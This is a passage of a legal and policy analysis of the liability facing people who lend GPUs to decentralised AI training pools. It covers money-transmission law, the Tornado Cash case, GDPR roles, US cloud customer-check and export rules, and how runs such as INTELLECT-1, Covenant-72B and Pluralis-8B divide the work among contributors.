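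FinCEN's guidance also covers mining pools, which resemble training pools. Members combine their computers to earn cryptocurrency for processing transactions, and the pool's leader distributes the proceeds. FinCEN did not consider this distribution money transmission unless the leader also stored the members' cryptocurrency for them. By the same reasoning, a training pool's coordinator could pay contributors in tokens without becoming a money transmitter, and a contributor who receives them would be even less likely to be one.

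### Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash case has tested how much a lack of control protects people from liability. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency into a common pot and withdraw it to a new address, which makes the deposit and withdrawal hard to link. Its developers gave up the power to alter the main contracts in 2020. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

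A group of users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The court reasoned that the sanctions law covers property, which a person must be able to own, and that a contract nobody can alter does not qualify because nobody can exclude others from it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to the Crypto Valley Journal. A published AI model resembles these contracts in that nobody can recall it, though people may still own rights in it. By contrast, a training run in progress has a coordinator who can stop it and whom the Treasury could sanction directly.

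The ruling protected the software but not the people who created it. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, with conspiracies to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Judge Katherine Polk Failla held before trial that the last offence does not require control over the money, a broader reading than FinCEN's. Prosecutors then dropped the allegation that Storm failed to register and relied instead on the part of the statute that covers moving funds the defendant knows to be criminal.

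In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on that count, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that supports him, reported that no sentencing date had been set. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict for lack of evidence. She heard arguments in 2026 but showed no sign of deciding soon, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. In August 2026 she moved the retrial on the other two counts to 26 April 2027 and had still not ruled on his request, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

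The DeFi Education Fund has warned that if the conviction stands, prosecutors could pursue any developer whose code strangers later misuse. But the government accused Storm of running and profiting from a business that he knew was moving stolen money, not just of writing code. It did not charge the operators of the Ethereum nodes that carried out every Tornado Cash transaction. In his speech about code written without ill intent, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti also said that the Justice Department would not approve new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and the accused has no custody or control of users' assets. A new administration could change that policy.

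### Bills to protect people without control

Several bills would turn the idea of control into law. The U.S. Senate's *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (2026), which Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced in January, would exempt "non-controlling" developers and providers from money transmission rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes this group as people who write code or maintain infrastructure but cannot move users' funds on their own. It also reports on a companion bill in the House, H.R. 7332, which went to the Judiciary Committee in February.

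Supporters then added the Senate proposal to the Clarity Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets, as section 604, according to the Cato Institute. The House had passed the Clarity Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, a procedural motion to advance it failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026), so the United States had no such statute by then.

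Passing the bill would do little for GPU contributors directly, because it concerns only money transmission. They could cite it as a sign of what Congress considers fair, but control means something different in the two settings. A node operator who cannot touch a user's money cannot steal or launder it alone, but a contributor with no control over a model still helps create it.

### When a node is responsible for personal data

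European data protection law also makes responsibility depend on who decides how data is used. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller determines why and how personal data is processed, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026.

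Some nodes only check that a transaction meets technical criteria and that its sender is able to make it. The EDPB accepts that these nodes might not be controllers. Others choose which transactions to include in the next block, or agree with one another to change the blockchain's rules. If such choices give them a decisive influence over the purposes and essential means of the processing, they can be controllers, alone or jointly.

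Charles Kerrigan, Lisa McClory and Tom Marshall objected to the EDPB's draft in *Response to EDPB Consultation on Data and Blockchains* (2025), arguing that nodes on open blockchains never determine the purposes or means of processing and cannot control the data. The EDPB (2026) kept its case-by-case approach and refused to treat decentralisation as a reason to exempt public blockchains. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules, as it had already done in its work on ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, a coordinator could not excuse a breach by saying that somebody's data cannot be removed from a finished model.

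In most training pools the coordinator picks the data and the purpose, so a contributor whose machine handles text about real people looks more like a processor than a controller. A processor must still have a binding contract with the controller and follow its instructions, and the EDPB warns that one who does not meet these conditions would count as a controller. A permissionless pool would have to include such a contract in its sign-up process. Contributors who vote on which data to use would come closer to being joint controllers, and under the GDPR each party responsible for the same harm may have to pay the victim in full.

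The EDPB strongly encourages node operators who do make the decisions to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would be the controller in their place.

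## Customer checks at cloud providers, 2021 to 2026

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet, often by the hour, so a customer can use a thousand GPUs for a week without buying any. Since 2021 the United States government has tried several times to make cloud providers follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. Under such rules, a provider that skipped a required check would break the law even if the customer turned out to be harmless.

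The officials who drafted these rules had large data centres in mind, but some definitions are so broad that they could cover a person who rents out one graphics card from home.

### From hackers to AI training

On 19 January 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers who kept no record of their customers' names.

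The department asked for comments that September and received 21. According to the responses, providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters predicted that skilled hackers would get around any identity check, and others predicted that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, added a second concern, that foreign customers might rent American computers to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. The order required providers to report such training. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published draft regulations under both orders on 29 January 2024, titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

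The draft never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. After returning to office, Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. That revocation did not cover Trump's own 2021 order, on which the identity checks rested. The draft remains the most detailed American attempt to define a provider of computing power, and a future government could start from it.

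### Would one home GPU have counted?

The draft applied to any "U.S. person", whether an individual or an organisation, who offered an infrastructure-as-a-service product. BIS defined this as a product or service, including free trials, that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the consumer run software that is "not predefined". BIS considered exempting small businesses but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could use an unregulated small provider to reach the whole network.

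Read literally, this covers an American who rents out a graphics card at home and lets strangers run whatever they like on it, so that person would have had the same basic duties as Amazon.

A contributor to a training pool is harder to fit into the draft's definition of a cloud provider, because the coordinator usually cannot run any software it likes on the contributor's machine. The contributor installs one program that does one job, which resembles the predefined software that the definition excluded. A pool whose program accepted any task the coordinator sent would be much closer to a cloud service. The draft also assumed that a customer opens an account with the provider, but in a pool the contributor signs up. Lending a graphics card for free would not have exempted the contributor, because the definition included free services.

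The rules on resellers would have affected owners who rent out their cards through a marketplace. BIS treated an American reseller as a provider in its own right, so an American marketplace would have had to check its own foreign customers. If the marketplace was foreign, the card owner would have had to make sure that it kept a written identification program, and to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the owner knew that the marketplace had not corrected its failings, the owner would have had 30 days to end the relationship. BIS was presumably thinking of large cloud companies and their foreign distributors, but the definitions did not limit these duties to them.

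### What the checks involved

Providers would have had to collect each prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers, but they would also have had to make reasonable efforts to check any customer's claim to be American. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the individuals who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least a quarter of it.

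BIS let providers choose how to verify customers, using documents, other evidence or both. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome. Providers had to have a plan for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when they could not verify the customer. They had to keep records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Each year they had to review their programs, certify them to the department and report how often verification had failed.

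A provider could apply for an exemption by setting up a program to detect and deter abuse. The program would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and set out how staff should respond. The department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with criminal investigations and shared information with other providers. A senior manager would have to approve the program, which suggests that the drafters did not have in mind providers with a single graphics card and no staff.

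The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in a particular country, for up to a year at a time. Breaking the rules carried civil penalties, and criminal ones for deliberate violations.

### The cost of knowing a customer

BIS estimated that the rules would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many businesses the rules would cover. The low figure covers 25 large providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, since any of them might also resell cloud services. Neither figure includes individuals who rent out their own hardware.

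BIS estimated that a single firm would spend $1,806 for a manager and a lawyer to read the rule, $9,440 to write an identification program, at least $4,872 a year to update it and at least $1,729 a year to certify it. By those estimates, an individual provider would have faced about $17,850 in costs in the first year before checking any customers. Each check would have taken 20 minutes and cost $39. A graphics card that earned 40 cents an hour, day and night, would bring in about $3,500 a year.

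An owner who did all this personally would save the wages but still need about 140 hours. That figure is partly a result of the estimation method, since BIS asked only for a program appropriate to the provider's size, and a one-page program might have been enough for one card. Even so, most hobbyists would probably have stopped renting to strangers or ignored the rule.

BIS could not put a monetary value on the benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, made this its main criticism in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It pointed out that the government had first declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and had still published little about the threat or about what the new checks would add to existing measures. Without such evidence, nobody could tell whether the benefits justified the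 cost.

### Reporting a training run

A provider would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model that might be useful in cyberattacks. The report, due within 15 days, would have had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the model's weights.

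The duty depended on knowledge, which BIS defined as it does for export controls. A person knows something if they are aware that it is true or highly probable. An official may infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. This standard is lower than the one in the CyberBunker case.

In one of BIS's examples, an American company trains a large model for a foreign company on its own machines, in a building that belongs to a third company. The American company must report the training, and the owner of the building need not. All the examples involve one provider per training run. If several hundred contributors each supplied a small part of a run for a foreign coordinator, and counted as providers, the wording would seem to require a report from every one of them. Few could have completed it, because the coordinator is the one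 who knows the total number of operations.

Whether that could have happened depended on which models counted as large. BIS left the definition to later rules, but Biden's order had supplied interim figures.

### Thresholds for size and speed

In October 2023, Janet Egan, who later worked with Kryś on decentralised training, and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which helped make the case for checking only the largest customers. They observed that the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China but not the renting of the same chips over the internet. They argued that renting suits regulation better than selling, because a provider can limit a customer's use and cut off access at any time, whereas a sold chip is hard to recall.

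Egan and Heim wanted the government and industry to agree on a threshold of computing power above which providers would have to identify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change with the technology, and the rules would not affect developers well below the frontier. A person renting out one GPU would have no duties under the scheme.

Biden's order, signed the same month, and California's Senate Bill 1047 both took this approach. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and on operators of "computing clusters". Whenever a customer used enough capacity to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's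 training promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The export rule of November 2026 also has a threshold, but that threshold is in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

| Rule | Computation used for the model | Capacity of the machines | Connection between the machines |
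|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reports on foreign customers (revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations a second | Over 100 gigabits a second, all in one data centre |
| California SB 1047, checks by cluster operators (vetoed September 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | At least 10²⁰ operations a second | Over 100 gigabits a second |
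| Export rule on remote access (in force since 19 November 2026) | No threshold | More than 12,000,000 TPP | No minimum speed; linked data centres count together |

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with the 24 gigabytes of memory that Pluralis required, performs roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. One such card running continuously would need almost 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 330 of them would need about 29 years. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 300,000 cards.

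A large enough pool could in theory reach these sizes, but its connections would be too slow to qualify. Data centres link their machines at hundreds of gigabits a second, while a good home connection carries about one. Biden's order also excluded pools because it counted only machines in the same data centre. The California bill did not include that condition, so a company's buildings could have counted as one cluster if fast enough cable joined them.

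The speed requirement protects hobbyists, and it made sense when only machines with fast connections could train a large model together. As pools get better at working over slow connections, a developer could get around the rule by training a model of the regulated size on machines that nobody had to report.

### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau, wherever the company operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement covers these companies, after other rule changes had cast doubt on this. Here,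 "restricted company" means a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of those places.

A restricted company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in a third country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 partly addressed this. Among other things, it would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. BIS warned cloud providers that they could be aiding and abetting a violation if they trained such a model for a customer who then exported the weights without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) records the advice that followed, which was to ask customers whether they planned to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was required. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would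 not enforce the rule.

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models for restricted companies. It relied on older controls that forbid help with weapons of mass destruction or with the work of certain foreign military intelligence services. A company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for one of those purposes on behalf of a restricted company. A provider that already had the chips might need a licence before using them that way.

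The statement also covered Americans who supplied no chips. An American needs a licence to provide any support or service that they know will help to train a model of this kind. The rule sets no minimum amount of help and applies whether or not the person runs a business. Its wording covers a contributor with a single card more easily than that of any other rule in this area.

An American who joins a pool run by a company in Shanghai would need a licence on this ground only if they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the model was meant for weapons or military intelligence. The company being Chinese would not be enough. They would have little reason to suspect a military use if the pool were publicly training a general chatbot, but strong reason if the coordinator described its purpose as helping an army's signals intelligence.

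In January 2026 BIS made customer checks a condition of some chip licences. Applicants had to show that the buyer would use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. BIS also required a list of remote users connected with eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The checks that the 2024 draft would have imposed on every American provider thus became mandatory for one group of chip buyers.

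### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a general rule on renting access to advanced chips. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while BIS collects comments. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chips. The legal text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence throughout, following an executive order.

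The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows they are for a data centre that will give restricted companies a significant volume of computing power. Renting out the computing power does not itself require a licence under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or 2,270 RTX 4090 cards. This is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order, measured in the same units.

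The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider keeping restricted customers on separate machines.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 draft, so BIS expects exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns or controls them. This amounts to a customer check, but it has no set list of documents and applies only where restricted companies may be involved.

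The duty to get a licence falls mainly on whoever exports or transfers the chips. If a data centre abroad bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving restricted ones above the threshold, that change of use counts as a transfer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. A data centre that was already serving restricted companies has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

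BIS decides each application on its merits. It exempted the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also required licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement has an exception for companies based in the United States. In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

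### A home GPU under the export rules

Some gaming cards are powerful enough to count as advanced chips. The RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, and sellers have needed a licence to send it to China since 2023. The card is therefore a controlled item, but the November rule is unlikely to affect what its owner does with it at home.

An owner in the United States who rents a card to a restricted company does not export it, because the card stays in the country. The rule concerns data centres abroad, so a person in the United States could break it by shipping cards to one, but not simply by letting a foreign customer log in.

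For an owner in Germany, for example, a change of use could in principle count as a transfer. But one card is about a two-thousandth of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and nobody would ordinarily call a flat a data centre. A pool is a harder case, because several thousand such cards training a model for a Chinese coordinator would together exceed the threshold. BIS could argue that the homes are linked data centres, since a pool shares resources and balances workloads over a network. It would first have to persuade a court that a home with one graphics card is a data centre, and then show that the contributor knew both who the coordinator was and roughly how large the pool had grown. Pluralis's pool of 330 machines would have reached about a seventh of the threshold even if every machine had held an RTX 4090.

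The risk is greater for someone who rents out a roomful of cards, or for a company that combines many small owners' capacity and sells it as one service. Unlike the owner of a single card, such a company knows its total capacity and its customers.

### Marketplaces between owner and customer

Websites such as Vast.ai, RunPod and Salad let people rent out their spare graphics cards. The owner, usually called a host, installs the marketplace's software and sets a price or accepts the site's rate. The customer opens an account with the marketplace and pays it for access to a machine. The owner gets a share of the payment and seldom learns who the customer is.

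Most of the checking on these sites protects the customer from the owner. Vast.ai tests machines before it marks them as verified. RunPod has told customers in its documentation that its terms forbid hosts to inspect their data. An owner who must not look at a customer's work has a good reason for not knowing what it was, as a Tor exit operator does. That reason would be weaker if police or the marketplace had told the owner about a specific customer and the owner kept the machine available.

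Salad lets gamers earn rewards by running customers' jobs on their idle computers. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that some of the jobs generated pornographic images, and that Salad had a setting for whether a gamer's machine would accept adult content. Such a setting gives owners some control over the type of work their machines do without revealing the customer. It also creates evidence that an owner who accepts adult content knew the machine might generate it.

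A marketplace is the natural place for identity checks on rented home GPUs because it has each customer's account, payment record and usage times for each machine, and it can check a customer once on behalf of thousands of owners. If a customer used several of those machines to train an abuse-image generator, investigators could ask the marketplace for the customer's name and would have less reason to search the owners' homes. If a customer rents a card and connects it to a training pool, the customer is the contributor, and the card's owner is one step further from the model.

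## Training over the internet by strangers, 2024 to 2026

People lent spare computing power to strangers long before anyone trained AI models this way. Volunteers' machines searched radio recordings for signs of alien life for SETI@home and simulated how proteins fold for Folding@home. Each machine could finish its piece alone and send back the result. Training a model is harder to divide because it proceeds in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In each step, the program predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error and slightly adjusts billions of parameters. Machines that share this work must keep exchanging results over internet connections, which can be a thousand times slower than those inside a data centre.

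From 2024, developers found ways to train models while exchanging much less data between machines. When the AI company Nous Research published one method that August, the programmer Willison (2024) thought it might let thousands of home users pool their GPUs, as SETI@home had pooled computers. The runs that followed involved tens or hundreds of contributors, often with hardware that few homes contain. They also differed in how they divided the work, which determines what a contributor's machine holds and what its owner could find out.

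### A full copy on every machine

In data-parallel training, each participant holds the whole model and trains it on a different part of the data. The startup Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (word fragments). According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 independent providers supplied the machines, up to 14 at a time, in five countries. Each machine had eight Nvidia H100 chips.

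Each machine trained its own copy of the model for about 38 minutes. The machines then spent a few minutes averaging their changes, and all continued from the same new version. A machine that joined late copied the entire model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. A machine that stopped communicating for six seconds was removed automatically.

Prime Intellect announced that anyone could contribute, but Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* explained that people could at first do so only by renting H100s that the company had selected, at around $20 an hour, or about $14,400 a month. Such a contributor pays for a machine but never handles it, and so resembles a donor more than a supplier of equipment. Jaghouar and colleagues call the providers, both companies and individuals, "compute sponsors", while Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1*, the model's official description, calls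 them community contributors. These labels would matter less to a court than who paid whom.

The company let anyone contribute computing power to its next project. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how this permissionless network trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks its answers. By March 2026, Covenant AI had also used a permissionless network for pre-training, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Its model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens.

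Joining required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips but no approval. The organisers coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn rewards for computing. According to *Covenant-72B*, at least 70 participants contributed to the model. The true number may be higher, because the paper counts identification numbers on the blockchain, which can change owners.

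A round of training lasted about 21 minutes. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes, compressed the changes into an update, and uploaded it to online storage that all the others could read. A validator, a program that scores participants, then chose which updates to use. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates and applied them to their own copy, so the copies stayed identical.

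On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round, and the validator accepted 16.9 updates. Roughly three in ten updates therefore had no effect on the model. The participants who sent them did not contribute to the result, which could matter in a civil claim that depends on who helped to cause a loss.

The validator also checked that participants had used their assigned data. Each participant downloaded a portion of the training text, and the validator compared how much their update improved the model's predictions on that portion and on other text. A larger improvement on the other text earned a negative score. The check deters people from copying someone else's update. It could also give a copyright owner useful evidence, because a participant who kept earning rewards very probably had the assigned text on their machine and trained on it.

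### Four layers out of 32

Pluralis instead built Agora on pipeline-parallel training, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. A language model processes text through its layers in order, each passing its results to the next. Avraham and colleagues divided the 32 layers of their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive groups. Pluralis's own machines ran the first six layers and the last six, and contributors could join only the five groups in between, each with four layers.

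The text never went to the contributors. Separate machines called trainers, which needed no GPU, read it from storage and sent it to a machine holding the first group of layers. That machine turned the words into lists of numbers, ran its calculations and returned the results to the trainer, which forwarded them to a machine holding the next group. After the machine holding the last group had measured the error, corrections travelled back by the same route, and each machine used them to adjust its own layers.

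A contributor's machine received numbers from a trainer, did calculations with them, and sent other numbers back. By design, it kept nothing from a batch of text after returning the result, so police who seized it would find four layers of parameters and no documents. But the numbers derive from the text, and a specialist might be able to recover some of it while the machine was running. A contributor to Agora is therefore much less exposed to a claim of copying than a Covenant participant, but might still face one.

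About 16 machines at a time trained each middle group of four layers, and four of those machines belonged to Pluralis. Each machine trained its own copy of the layers. Every 20 steps, Pluralis's machines averaged a twentieth of the parameters across all the copies to keep them similar. The contributors' machines only sent in their values and received the results, so the company controlled the step that combined their separate work into one model.

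*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes another way to divide the work. Each worker in the prototype trains one block of layers against its own target, without waiting for corrections from the rest of the model. The worker needs both the text and the right answers, so its owner could read the training data while holding only a fraction of the model. The prototype is small, and its main shared test used six workers inside a single machine, but it shows that access to the data can be separated from possession of the model. The law may attach different wrongs to each, with copying attached to the data and possession or supply attached to the model.

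### Getting into Agora

Pluralis runs a program called the Authorizer that controls who may join. Every machine must identify itself, and the program links it to a contributor's account, in practice a free Hugging Face account.

The Authorizer then runs several checks:

- It confirms that the machine is powerful enough. Besides a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the public run required 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a short response time.
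- It verifies that the owner is running the official program without alterations, since an altered one could corrupt the model.
- It can test whether other machines in the pool are able to reach the newcomer.

These checks protect the training run and do not cover who the person is, where they live or why they want to take part.

After passing, a machine waits in a queue, because too many machines joining at once could destabilise the network. The Authorizer assigns it a group of layers, usually the group most short of capacity, and the machine downloads those layers while it waits.

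When a machine is admitted, the Authorizer issues it a credential, a small digitally signed file that ties the machine's identity to a cryptographic key and states when the credential expires. Whenever two machines connect, each checks the other's credential without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials are short-lived, so the operator can remove someone by declining to renew one. The operator can also bar a single machine or every machine under one identity, although a barred person could presumably return with a new account.

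The layers that a newly admitted machine has downloaded are usually out of date, so for its first 400 steps it only receives updates. This takes about five and a half hours at the run's pace of about 50 seconds a step. For the next 100 steps it processes real data, but the system leaves its parameters out of the averages. A contributor who left an hour after joining would therefore have added nothing to the model.

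### What the coordinator writes down

The Authorizer keeps a lasting database of accounts and their machines, including each machine's assigned layers and recent activity. A second program, the Health Monitor, regularly records which machines are present. This history would otherwise be lost, because the network's own directory deletes a machine's entry soon after the machine stops communicating. Avraham and colleagues describe the Health Monitor's record as the only one from which the operator can reconstruct who took part and when.

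A contributor's machine reports its activity to the operator, including how much data it processes and how heavily it uses its GPU. A public dashboard shows each participating machine's location and performance, and finished runs remain visible there. An innocent contributor could use these records to show that they left before a project changed its purpose.

But the records describe machines much better than people. The run received 3.3 million requests to join, from 612 internet addresses, and admitted 208 of those addresses at least once. The 330 machines belonged to 176 operators. Avraham and colleagues thank the operators and write that "many of them are unknown to us personally". A claimant would have to trace an account or an internet address to a named person, as film companies did with BitTorrent.

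Contributors might be easier to identify than the word "consumer" suggests. RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards made up 55 per cent of the machines, and professional or data-centre cards the rest. Half of the machines had more than about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer needs. Many contributors were therefore probably renting servers, in which case a hosting company would have their payment details.

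For Covenant, a public blockchain records which identification numbers took part, and each participant's updates pass through storage that belongs to them. The blockchain does not show who owns a number, and the number may have been sold since the training. Investigators would be more likely to identify a participant through the company that provided the storage, or through an exchange where the participant sold their rewards.

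### Who has the complete model

Every Covenant participant held the complete model throughout the run, as did every provider of an INTELLECT-1 machine. Each could have kept a copy, tested it, trained it further or given it away. This mattered less because the organisers of both runs published the models, including versions from partway through training. If a model were illegal, holding all of it would be decisive, because a person with a full copy of an abuse-image generator clearly possesses it. It is much harder to say what someone with only four of its layers possesses.

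No contributor to Pluralis-8B held the complete model, but the company, Pluralis, had everything it needed to assemble it. Pluralis had machines in all seven groups and saved their layers to cloud storage every 500 steps. The dashboard also reported the model's scores on standard tests during training, which required running all the groups together. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the complete model. That is true of any one machine but hard to accept for the company. Because Pluralis could assemble the model, it is the natural party to answer for what the model can do.

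A contributor could try to collect the missing parts by leaving and rejoining until the Authorizer had assigned them every group of layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) finds that in a long training run, even someone with a small share of the machines is likely to succeed. In Pluralis-8B the attack could have yielded at most 20 of the 32 layers, because the company kept the first and last groups to itself.

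The proposed remedy is to scramble the layers at regular intervals. One machine multiplies its parameters by a random matrix, and its neighbour multiplies by the inverse. The two changes cancel out while the machines work together, but layers taken at different times no longer fit. In tests on two small models, 10,000 rounds of scrambling left the results practically unchanged. Making mismatched layers work together took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train from scratch.

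The motive is commercial. If nobody can take a copy of the model, the pool can charge for its use and share the revenue with contributors. The pool could also cut off a customer who misuses the model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. But contributors could not test the model they helped train, and receiving a share of the revenue would strengthen the argument that they were partners in the business.

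### What contributors are told

Contributors to Pluralis-8B knew that the training text was FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pluralis used 500 billion of the dataset's 1.3 trillion tokens. Knowing the dataset told contributors what kind of material was involved, but nobody could check the rights in millions of web pages. That knowledge would not amount to the specific knowledge that a list of pirated books would give. Avraham and colleagues aimed to show that the system could sustain a realistic training run, not to build a leading model.

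Covenant-72B's text also came mainly from the web, through the DCLM collection, with some code, mathematics and instructions near the end of training. Participants downloaded their share as numerical codes, which they could turn back into words with a public tool, even if few had any reason to. Under the rule on wilful blindness, a participant who had heard rumours of illegal material in the data would have risked liability by choosing not to check.

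After the shared run, the organisers trained the model further on conversations and instructions to make a chat assistant. Participants had no part in this step, which shapes how a model responds to requests, including harmful ones. If someone misuses the assistant, the participants can fairly say that it differs from the model they trained.

Contributors to CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, from 2026, have less information about what they are training. The project offers a small model with random starting values, which its clients are supposed to download and train together. Its description covers the architecture in detail and lists research, education and distributed training as the intended uses, but it doesn't identify any training data. It also gives two sizes for the model, about 502 million and about 658 million parameters. The project has a permissive licence, and the only credited author is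 a developer with the username Vxtzq.

Hobby projects often look like this at the start, and a model this small is unlikely to be dangerous by itself. But a contributor could not tell from the description what text their machine would process. If a dispute arose, the contributor might also be easier to find than the coordinator. A careful person would ask about the data before joining and keep a record of the answer.

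Large companies may recruit contributors too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) reports a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming computers, with possible rewards for their owners. Such a company would be easy to identify and able to pay damages. Owners who opted in through a console's settings might know very little about the models being trained, and would therefore bear little liability.

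### Leaving, and stopping the run

Contributors to these runs could switch off their own machines, but none could stop the training alone. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time, and others were waiting to replace those who left. Around step 40,000 of the run's 60,000, a large group of contributors disappeared at once. The model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Pluralis kept four machines of its own in each middle group, so the run could in principle have continued slowly with no contributors at all.

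Covenant's organisers depended more on their participants. When fewer people took part than expected, the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach the planned number of tokens. A mass departure in protest at a run's purpose would therefore have had some effect.

Pluralis, the coordinator, could stop admitting machines, let the credentials expire, or shut down the first and last groups, which the model needs to process any text. A judge who wanted to stop a run like Pluralis-8B would need to issue an order to only one company.

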